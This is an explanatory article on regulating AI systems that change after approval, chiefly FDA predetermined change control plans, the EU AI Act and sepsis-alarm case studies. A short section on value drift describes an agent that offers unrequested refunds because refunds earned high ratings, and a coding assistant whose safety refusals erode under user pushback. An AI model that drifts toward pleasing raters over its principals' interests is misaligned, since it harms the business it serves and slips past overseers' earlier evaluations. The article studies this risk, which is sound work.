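# Regulating adaptive AI systems that change after approval

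## Why are systems that change after approval hard to regulate?

An adaptive AI system changes its behaviour after release, whether through retraining, learning in use, stored memory or altered components. Most safety approval suits products that stay the same. A regulator examines a drug or a machine before it goes on sale, judges it safe enough for a stated use, and expects what people buy to match what it examined. This approach works badly for ordinary software, which makers patch frequently, and worse for software that learns. Much of the regulatory work on the problem comes from American medical device regulation, under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024.

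### One version, at one time

The FDA has authorised AI-enabled devices since 1995 and regulates them much as it regulates other devices. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, the agency evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A maker who later wants to make a change that matters for safety generally has to file again.

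Approved medical devices change often. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,678 devices that had come through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, by the end of 2024. Their makers had filed 53,315 supplements, the paperwork for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness, or about 32 per device. The regime can handle many changes as long as each one is defined and submitted separately. The maker decides on a change, tests it, documents it and submits it, and the regulator compares the new version with the old one. This process runs into trouble when a system's behaviour shifts without a defined change for the maker to submit.

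The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, acknowledged that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". It distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which give the same result every time they receive the same input, from adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. An adaptive algorithm first learns how to change, for example from new cases in its training data, and the update occurs when the new version goes into use. The same patient's readings may therefore produce different answers before and after the update, and test results from before it describe a version that is no longer in use.

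That definition of "locked" no longer works well, because a chatbot usually draws each word at random from a set of probabilities and so can answer the same question in two ways without any change to its model. It makes more sense to call a system locked if its model stays fixed after approval unless the maker releases a new version. Nearly all medical AI on sale is locked in this sense. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of AI devices with FDA clearance or authorisation at over 1,500 by June 2026, and reports that makers generally lock them once they reach the market.

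### Freeze it or let it change

Suppose a regulator approves a hospital alarm that reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and warns staff when sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks likely. A year later, the hospital has the records of thousands more patients. Should the regulator have authorised only the version it saw, or an alarm that can learn from those records? Babic and coauthors posed this question for medical AI in general and called it the "update problem", and *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* discusses it under that name.

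If a regulator allows only the version it approved, the hospital loses whatever the model could have learned from new records. For example, the health-records company Epic Systems released a sepsis alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018 and a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had also switched to a different type of model, so the improvement can't all be due to newer data, but a strict freeze would have ruled out both the newer data and the new model type.

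A frozen model also becomes outdated as conditions around it change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked alerts from the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and kept their sicker patients. But even correct alerts went to wards whose sepsis routines mostly assumed a bacterial infection.

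If the regulator lets the alarm change freely, its performance can shift in ways that a single score doesn't show. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues retrained a sepsis model ten times and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. Between the sixth and seventh retraining, the share of sepsis cases it caught fell from 81% to 70%, while its ranking score was 0.922 both times. The researchers had designed the data for those rounds to provoke such swings, so the size of the drop doesn't show what to expect from ordinary retraining. The kind of drop is still worrying, because a hospital that bought such an alarm based on its first test would now be running one with a different balance between missed cases and false alarms, which no regulator had reviewed.

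Regulators have mostly chosen to freeze systems at approval. China's device regulator does not allow devices to learn in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. It also requires a new filing if retraining on new data changes performance by a statistically significant amount, which on its face includes improvements. The EU's medical device rules do not explicitly cover self-learning software, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that makers may lock their models as a result. Both the US and the EU now have a middle course for changes that a maker can foresee. The FDA can authorise a list of future changes along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan, and the AI Act requires a fresh assessment only after a "substantial modification".

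### Who is who under the AI Act

The EU AI Act does at least cover systems that change. *Article 3* defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It also defines most of the terms used to argue about who is responsible when that happens. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the terms below.

The *provider* is the company that develops the sepsis alarm, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* is the hospital, which uses the alarm professionally. The alarm's *intended purpose* is the use the provider means it for, including the context and conditions of use. This covers uses described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, so the provider widens the purpose if it advertises early warning in children in a brochure. The close counterpart in American law is "intended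 use". A *conformity assessment* is the procedure that demonstrates whether a system the Act classes as high-risk meets the Act's requirements.

A *general-purpose model* is a model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots. If the alarm's maker builds its next product on another company's general-purpose model, it will depend on decisions that the model's provider makes for its own reasons.

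### Six ways for behaviour to change

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 ways to alter a trained model, sorted by criteria such as what changes and how long the change lasts. For a regulator, it matters at least as much who makes the change and whether the label records it.

| What changes | Who makes the change | Does a new version number mark it? |
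|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining on newer data | The provider, sometimes together with the deployer | Usually, though local versions may share a number |
| Continuous learning | The software, with no human step for each change | Often not |
| Stored memory | The software, out of its users' requests and feedback | No |
| New prompts or tools | The provider or the deployer | Only if someone chooses to record it |
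| A different underlying model | The model's supplier | Depends on the name the customer calls it by |
| The environment, around an unchanged model | Nobody in particular | No |

A version label can mislead even when retraining is scheduled, which looks like the simplest case. Before switching on version 2 of the Epic model, each of the four health systems fine-tuned it, adjusting its parameters on records of its own past patients. The model gives each patient a risk score out of 100, and the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. Differences between the patients explain some of this gap, and the study could not show how the untuned model would have performed because every site had tuned its copy. Still, "version 2" evidently refers to a family of models. Epic counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025.

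With continuous learning, a system changes without a person making each update. An alarm of this sort might adjust itself each night using the day's discharges, and an inspector would learn very little from a version number that went up every night. Continuous learning remains uncommon. A 2026 position paper by José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors describes changes to a model's internal weights after deployment as still a research topic, while memory features are already widely used.

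Memory can change a system's behavior without changing the model. The software keeps notes on earlier interactions and supplies them to the model with the next request. A sepsis assistant might note that a surgeon keeps dismissing its warnings about post-operative fevers, and then stop giving those warnings. An inspector who compared the model file with the approved one would find the two identical.

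Editing one sentence of a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, can also change how a chatbot treats all its users at once. Three times in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its makers blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a faulty update for the third. Tools let the software act. An alarm that can order antibiotics poses very different risks from one that can only display a warning, even if both use the same model.

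A change to the supplier's model is harder for the alarm's maker to see. Companies that rent out language models over the internet typically offer each one under two kinds of name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains that a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" points to one fixed version, while plain "gpt-4o" points to whatever the supplier currently serves, so weights, prompts and safety filters can all change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reviews evidence that updates which improve a model's average performance can make it worse at particular tasks.

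Using a model's dated name helps, up to a point. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a tiny request every hour to 189 model services, run by ten companies, for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to candidates for the first word, or piece of a word, of its reply. These probabilities vary between requests even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over time and looked for differences too large to be chance. They found about three dozen likely changes, nine of them among 14 services at one company. Their method can't distinguish a new model from the old one running on new hardware, so some of these changes may have been harmless. They also point out that regulators who carry out an initial assessment assume the supplier will keep serving the same model, and that customers have had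 no practical way to check.

Suppliers also eventually shut off old versions. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that, in the open-source applications it studied, four in five switches from a retired model came after it had stopped working. A provider whose model has already been shut off has to deploy a replacement before testing it.

Statisticians divide the kind of change in the table's last row, the COVID-19 case, into two types. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a ward fills with older patients. Under *concept drift*, that relation changes, so the same readings now mean something different. The environment also includes people. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* argues that reviewing an update gets much harder once the regulator considers the whole system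 of care around the software, since an alarm helps patients only if staff respond to it.

### Accuracy and values

So far the worry has mostly been that a system gets worse at its job, but it could also start doing a somewhat different job. *Value drift* is a change after release in the goals or priorities that a system's behaviour expresses, not in its accuracy at a task. The Alignment Forum's *value drift* entry also applies the term to people, whose values may shift with experience in ways they never intended. Applied to software, the term describes what the behaviour favours and need not imply that the program wants anything.

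If a shop's automated customer-service agent begins to misread the dates on receipts and refuses refunds the shop owes, it has become less accurate. If it reads every receipt correctly but starts offering refunds to people who never asked for one, because refunds earned high ratings in the past, it has begun to put ratings ahead of the shop's interests. A quiz on the shop's refund policy would detect the loss of accuracy but not the change in priorities. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses unrequested refunds to illustrate how accumulated memory can change an agent's behavior without retraining.

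The sepsis alarm has a mild version of this problem. The retrained model caught fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms, while its ranking score stayed the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one missed case is worth, which is a question of priorities. But a hospital can set that number and test the model against it. A general-purpose model makes similar trade-offs across a huge range of tasks, and nobody has written down the right answer for most of them.

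Value drift is a change in the model, whereas *alignment drift*, as Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi use the term, is a change in society's safety or cultural standards while the model stays the same. Value drift can also happen without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns on the job for six months. Its users occasionally push back when it refuses a request, and it gradually refuses less. *SEABench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that update themselves, calls the general pattern "endogenous misalignment", in which an agent becomes unsafe through the same learning from ordinary feedback that was supposed to make it more useful.

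## How does the FDA approve changes in advance?

A maker that wants to retrain an approved alarm every year would normally have to file with the FDA each time. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it seek permission once, in advance. The maker describes the retraining in its application to sell the device and lists the tests that every new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker runs those tests itself and does not have to file again to release a version that passes. The FDA reviews the procedure for producing new versions, but may not see the versions until long after hospitals have started using them.

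### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA first described these plans in its 2019 discussion paper. It accepted some of them before any statute mentioned them, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Congress gave the agency explicit authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute under which the FDA regulates devices.

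Section 515C covers two routes to market. In premarket approval, the maker must show that its device is safe and effective. In the far more common 510(k) route, it must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Under the statute, a maker on either route can skip the usual filing for a change that is "consistent with" its authorised plan. The FDA can attach conditions, including labelling, performance requirements for each change, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

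Congress allows the FDA to approve a plan "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". On a plain reading, the device has to be good enough on the day the FDA authorises it, so a maker can't get a weak alarm authorised by promising to train it properly later. The FDA holds that its finding also has to cover each change in the plan. The statute also requires 510(k) devices to remain substantially equivalent to their predicates.

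Devices that have no predicate but don't need premarket approval take a third route, called De Novo, which section 515C doesn't mention. The FDA authorises plans for these devices under its general De Novo powers, and expects to write any requirements for the plan into the special rules it creates for each new type of device.

The FDA sets out the details in a guidance document. It published a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, compared the two and found few substantive differences. The most visible was in the title, which now covers all AI-enabled devices, not just those using machine learning.

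The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's accompanying summary (2025) lists no changes and describes the same three-part plan and three routes to market. The 2024 version already had everything that *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists in the reissue, including a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The reissue seems to have left the framework unchanged, though it may have changed some of the wording.

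The guidance is not binding on its own. In FDA guidance documents, "should" means that something is recommended, and a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law. An authorised plan has more force because the maker is exempt from filing only if it follows the plan.

### What goes into a plan

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new filing. The maker documents smaller changes in its own records, as it would for any device. The FDA recommends dividing the plan into a Description of Modifications, a Modification Protocol and an Impact Assessment.

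**Description of Modifications.** The maker lists each change it intends to make and gives a reason for it. The FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. A promise that the model will keep improving would not meet that standard. The agency gives three types of change that may qualify:

- better measured performance, for example from retraining on new data of the same kind from the same population;
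- new or altered inputs, such as readings from another brand of monitor, or the patient's age as an extra input;
- some changes in use, such as tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

Every change has to stay within the device's intended use and, in general, its "indications for use", meaning the conditions and patients the device is labelled for. The maker of a sepsis alarm labelled for adults could plan to retrain it for adults on dialysis, but probably not for children. The FDA sets these limits because it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would be safe and effective in a use nobody has tested. It may allow exceptions, such as using the device with an additional component. It decides case by case, so it may reject a change for one device that it accepts for another.

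The **Modification Protocol**, the longest part of the plan, describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The FDA expects it to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Under data management, the maker explains where new data will come from and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The maker must also explain how it will establish the "reference standard", the best available judgment of each patient's true condition. For sepsis, several doctors might read the full record and decide whether the patient had it.

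The FDA also asks what happens if a maker reuses test data, which is a problem for devices with many updates. In each round of testing, the developers learn something about which versions score well on those patients. After enough rounds, a version may pass because it suits the test set, without working any better for other patients.

The maker states which parts of the software may change through retraining and what will trigger retraining. The trigger could be a certain amount of new data, drift in the data or a set date. If the maker also plans to change the model's structure, it must justify each change.

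For the performance evaluation, the maker chooses the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before it has a new version to test. It then compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because comparing it with only the most recent one would allow a slow decline. If each update could lose two percentage points of sensitivity (the share of true cases the device catches) and still pass, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

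A version that fails stays off the market, and the maker records the failure. The final guidance softened this slightly, and as Baumhardt points out, only an "unresolvable" failure now blocks a change. If the maker investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it can test again. That is sensible when, for example, faulty test equipment spoiled the results. But the maker carries out the investigation and has an obvious interest in finding that the plan was not at fault.

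In the update procedures, the maker explains how it will install a new version, tell users about it and watch for problems afterwards. If a device carries a unique device identifier (a code on the label), each new version or model needs its own. The FDA gives no rule for when a continuously learning alarm's nightly adjustments would together count as a new version.

**Impact Assessment.** For each change, the maker compares the device with only that change to the unchanged device and describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, retraining an alarm to ignore small fluctuations and accepting data from a monitor that smooths its readings might each be harmless, but together they could hide a patient's decline.

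The FDA suggests a table that matches every listed change to the methods for handling it, so that a reviewer can check that each one has a test. If the FDA finds problems with the plan that the maker can't fix, it can still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

### Automatic updates, local versions and rollback

The FDA does not rule out continuous learning. The maker has to state whether each change will be automatic, involve people, or both. The FDA says it "will consider" plans for automatic changes, but acknowledges that they are more complex and advises makers to discuss them with the agency before applying. It also suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. The guidance contains no sample limits, and none of its worked examples describes a device that updates itself without human involvement. A maker would have to work out most of the safeguards and persuade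 the reviewers that they are enough.

The maker also has to state in the plan whether a change will be global, with every device getting the same update, or local, with different versions for different hospitals or patients. For local changes, the maker explains which local conditions justify a separate version. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. The labelling should then describe site-specific changes, since a hospital needs to know which version it has.

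The FDA recommends that labelling tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should leave out changes it hasn't made yet, because they could mislead users. The agency also wants the device's public documents to include a summary of the plan, with the planned changes and the tests they must pass, though makers can withhold trade secrets.

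The guidance has very little on rollback. One question in an appendix is whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable", and another is whether users will be able to opt out of an update. The FDA presents these as questions to consider, and not all of them apply to every device, so it could in principle approve a plan with no way to reverse an update. This gap is surprising, particularly for local changes. A maker that has tuned its alarm separately for hundreds of hospitals can only go back if it has kept the earlier version for each one.

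### The patient monitor

The guidance ends with six hypothetical devices. The first is software for intensive care units that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor. When it detects the onset of "physiologic instability", it sounds an alarm so that staff can act quickly.

The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained version has to show a significant drop in the false-alarm rate. Its sensitivity can be lower than that of the original, unmodified device by no more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

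The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but it is easy to see how the test would work with some filled in. Suppose the original alarm catches 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The maker then has to show that the new version catches more than 87%, allowing for chance. Say the new version catches 89% of the episodes in the test:

| Episodes in the test | Share caught | 95% confidence interval | Result |
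|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 89% | about 87.5% to 90.5% | Pass: the whole interval is above 87% |
| 240 | 89% | about 85% to 93% | Fail: the true figure could be below 87% |

A small test therefore works against the maker, which is what a regulator would want. (The calculation treats the original 90% as exact. In practice it is an estimate too.)

In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained version passes both tests. The maker updates the labelling, tells its users, records the change and releases the new version without filing anything with the FDA.

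The FDA describes the aim as cutting false alarms while "maintaining or increasing" sensitivity, but a non-inferiority test allows some loss of sensitivity. With a three-point margin, the new alarm could miss up to 30 more episodes in every 1,000 and still be acceptable. The drop in false alarms could also be statistically significant but trivial if the test is large enough. A careful plan would set a minimum reduction in false alarms that is large enough to justify the extra missed episodes. The FDA asks makers what clinical considerations lie behind their criteria, so a reviewer could insist on such a minimum.

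In the second scenario, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the maker notices that the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one couldn't. The maker wants to add this to the indications for use. The plan has no methods for testing these predictions, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the FDA requires a new submission.

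In the example, the maker found the new ability by chance, and the filing comes up because the maker wants to advertise that ability. The FDA doesn't say what should happen if the maker noticed the ability and kept quiet, or never noticed it. The planned tests wouldn't have revealed the ability, since both of their measures were unchanged. A maker would still have to file for any unplanned change that could significantly affect safety, whether or not it advertised the change, but it would first have to notice the change and judge it significant.

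Other examples in the guidance show how narrow the permission is.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion image analysis for primary care | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Using images from a thermal camera; selling a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator settings adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, using a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
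| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more models of X-ray machine | Also detecting a collapsed lung |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection of abnormalities | Claiming better performance in a group of children it already covers |

The ultrasound case is the strictest. The device's indications already cover the children, and the software has become better at examining them, but the maker still has to file a new submission because it didn't list that change. The ventilator software's maker did list its change but couldn't follow the method it had promised.

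### What happens when a maker departs from the plan

Before each update, the maker decides for itself whether the change fits the plan. The change must be on the list, and the maker must carry it out as the protocol describes. If it meets both conditions, the maker documents it and goes ahead. Otherwise, the maker follows the ordinary rules for changing a device, which require a new submission for a significant change. Makers can ask the FDA when they are unsure.

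A maker can legally skip a planned change or file a normal application for it instead. But a maker deviates from the plan if it releases a version that failed its tests or was built with data the plan didn't allow. The device is then generally "adulterated" and "misbranded", the statute's terms for products that break its rules. In this case, the terms don't imply that anyone tampered with the device or printed a false label. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court for an injunction.

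These penalties work only if someone discovers the deviation. The maker generates the same evidence it would have sent to the FDA but keeps it in its own files. If it later applies to make another change, it summarises the updates made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate. This approach therefore depends heavily on the maker's quality system, which is its internal procedures for designing, checking and recording changes.

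The FDA has some power to turn away unreliable makers. It must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if it finds that the maker's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. It has more limited discretion over a 510(k) device, and can withhold clearance when a breach is substantially likely to pose a serious risk to health. Baumhardt wonders whether the agency will also refuse plans from makers with a record of poor control over design changes. That would make sense, because a plan relies on those controls.

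A maker usually has to file a new submission to change the plan itself. Otherwise, a maker whose new version missed its target could lower the target. The FDA intends to focus its review on the changed parts of the plan. For some 510(k) devices, it allows makers to amend a plan through a shorter application, the Special 510(k), but not to set up a first plan that way.

### Which version later devices have to match

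Preapproved changes could have caused a problem for the 510(k) route, where each new device gets to market by comparison with an older one, called its predicate. Suppose a company has updated its sepsis alarm five times under a plan, and a competitor wants to use that alarm as its predicate. If the predicate were the latest version, the competitor's device would be compared with something the FDA had never examined.

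Under section 515C, only the version of a device that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under its predetermined change control plan, can serve as a predicate. An updated version can serve as one once it has gone through its own 510(k) review.

The rule keeps unreviewed updates from setting the standard for other companies' products. But it also means the statutory minimum doesn't rise as the original device improves. If the five updates raised the alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, the competitor would still only have to match the 80% version.

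### The principles shared with Canada and the UK

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on five guiding principles for these plans in October 2023. The British copy is the MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). According to the principles, a plan should be:

- focused and bounded, with specific changes that stay within the intended use;
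- risk-based, so that the risks of each change shape the plan from the design stage onwards;
- evidence-based, with data gathered throughout the product's life to show that benefits still outweigh risks;
- transparent to users and regulators before and after each change;
- written from a "total product lifecycle" perspective, so that the maker keeps taking in new data and users' experience.

These principles are too general to settle any particular case. They set no limit on the size of a margin, for example, and have no rule on whether a device may update itself. They also don't change anyone's filing duties, which depend on national rules.

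Canada has put the idea into practice. Health Canada published guidance on machine-learning devices in February 2025. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, it covers Classes II, III and IV, the upper three of Canada's four risk classes. An agency official told RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, that the guidance includes these plans and that the agency is accepting them. A summary by NSF, a testing and certification organisation, also lists the plans as part of Canadian guidance published in March and April 2026.

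In the UK, the MHRA published the principles as guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) wrote in December that existing rules on reporting significant changes still needed adapting for machine learning. The principles alone did not exempt British manufacturers from those rules, whereas section 515C gives American manufacturers an exemption of this kind.

The same five headings have since spread more widely. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) in August. It uses the FDA's three-part structure under slightly different names and cites the 2023 principles. It is firmer than the FDA about the combined effect of changes, calling for continued monitoring and confirmation that the evidence still supports the device's intended use, whereas the FDA's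 Impact Assessment considers that effect mainly in advance.

The IMDRF also acknowledges that applications with a plan take longer to prepare and are harder to review, which could delay a product's launch. It suggests that a maker worried about delay could submit the plan with its first change instead of with its first application.

Each regulator decides whether to adopt the document, and adoption may take at least a year, according to a separate notice from the IMDRF (2026). Some countries may not accept such plans, and the EU's AI Act has its own exemption for changes that a provider plans in advance. Countries that accept the plans can still disagree about which changes need a filing, and some may not allow versions tailored to one hospital or patient. A company selling the ventilator software in several countries might have to offer site-specific retraining in some and a single global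 version in the rest.

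## Do pre-approved updates keep a device as good as it was?

There is too little experience with pre-approved updates to know yet. Few devices have a predetermined change control plan, and fewer makers have published a test of an update they made under one, though at least one has, for a lung-scan program called Fibresolve. A test of one update is also weak evidence of how a device will perform after ten or twenty, because small losses can add up. The evidence on long series of updates is mostly mathematics and simulation.

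### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found these plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they also checked whether the public documents for each plan included a list of the changes, the protocol for testing them, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The documents had all four for 72% of the plans. For the other dozen or so, at least one was missing, so a hospital can't find out a basic part of what the FDA agreed to.

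Other researchers get different totals. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. A 2026 review of radiology devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, counted 34 with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 make 50 in two years, more than Dabek's team found in three. Unless the researchers defined a device or a plan differently, at least one count must be wrong. The FDA's public database and summaries disagreed on 9 of the 34 radiology devices, so the reviewers had to settle those cases by hand.

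By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan, but the share with one seems to be rising. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 254 radiology authorisations in 2025, so 22 plans would be about 9% of them.

None of these devices appears to learn continuously, which fits Afdideh and colleagues' description of locking algorithms as the general practice. The FDA's product code for AI-based image-processing software covers only "nonadaptive" algorithms. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) warns makers that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". In radiology, most planned changes involve retraining, support for more equipment or adjustments to the algorithm.

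Some plans are still quite broad. Beacon Biosignals makes software that identifies sleep stages from brain recordings, and its plan covers most of the program. The company can change the signal processing before and after the model, the check on signal quality, or the model itself, as long as the aim is better performance. The FDA cleared the software with this plan in December 2023, a year before the agency asked in its final guidance for a small number of specific changes.

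### Why so few makers have one

Dabek and colleagues attribute the low numbers to "unidentified barriers". Companies with varying levels of experience had obtained plans, so unfamiliarity with the FDA is probably not the main barrier.

Joshua Oyster, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, doubted that a plan always saves time, since the FDA encourages makers to discuss it with the agency before they apply. He was speaking in an interview for Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* in October 2024. The FDA also wants only a "limited number" of changes but doesn't say how many, and Oyster expected the answer to vary between reviewers. Companies had few public examples to copy. He compared the plans to an older scheme that lets outside organisations review 510(k) applications. The share of applications reviewed under that scheme fell from 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% by 2020.

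Novelty is also a factor. In February 2025, BioWorld reported that a policy director at Roche Diagnostics thought both the FDA and the industry were moving cautiously.

Makers may also have a more ordinary reason for not using pre-approved update plans. Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) review in 2024 took 151 days. A maker that updates its device every two years could reasonably prefer a five-month wait to writing and defending a plan.

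The FDA has been steering makers towards change control plans. In April 2026 it refused a petition by the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, and suggested the plans could achieve some of the same aims, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. But in its letter the agency also described its review of every device it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection. It had put all of those applications on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the makers had won clearance for a similar device before.

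Under a plan, the maker judges its own test results, and the agency's record suggests that even experienced makers often misjudge them the first time.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors use it as an aid before resorting to invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the authorised version with the first update. The research team includes staff of IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

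Version 1 uses a model that analyses the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second model, which analyses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath), and combines the two models' results. If any of the three extra facts is missing, the program uses version 1.

IMVARIA trained the new component on the patients it had used to develop version 1. It then ran both versions on a separate group, the 300 patients from version 1's main trial. Of these, 83 had the disease and 217 had another lung disease. Doctors had surgical tissue to support the diagnosis for 95% of them.

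The update had to meet the fixed minimums from the original trial, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the device correctly clears.) Testing also had to show that the update was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
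|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed comfortably, since the low ends of both intervals are well above −10. It is much less clear whether version 2 is better, because it caught only three more patients and raised only three fewer false alarms, and both intervals include zero.

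The researchers also report a p-value of 1.00 from a paired test, but this doesn't show that the two versions were equally accurate. The test apparently compared how many patients each version flagged, regardless of whether it was right, and both flagged exactly 63. The versions disagreed about ten patients. Version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.11 on the same kind of test. This is mildly encouraging but weak evidence.

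The new inputs didn't improve detection among patients whose lung function was still good, where improvement was most needed. Both versions caught only 11.8% of cases in that group. Of the 300 patients, 29 had no record of forced vital capacity, so version 2 gave them version 1's answer.

The 10-point margin is generous. A version that really was 10 points less sensitive would miss about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 catches. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity on these patients was 31.0%. Oddly, this means that a smaller original trial, with its wider interval, would have justified a looser margin for every later update. For specificity, the fixed minimum of 80% is the tighter limit.

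The update followed the procedure as the FDA intended. The maker made one change from its list, tested it against the authorised version by a method it had set in advance, and found no sign of harm. The next update will be a harder case because Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the comparison version sometimes as the "originally authorized" one and sometimes as the "prior" one. These are the same program for now, but they will differ from version 3 onwards, and the choice between them will then matter a great deal.

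### Testing on the same patients again

By reusing the trial patients, IMVARIA compared both versions on identical cases, so a difference between them couldn't come from one having easier patients. It also avoided the cost of a new clinical study, which could easily have made such a small improvement not worth releasing.

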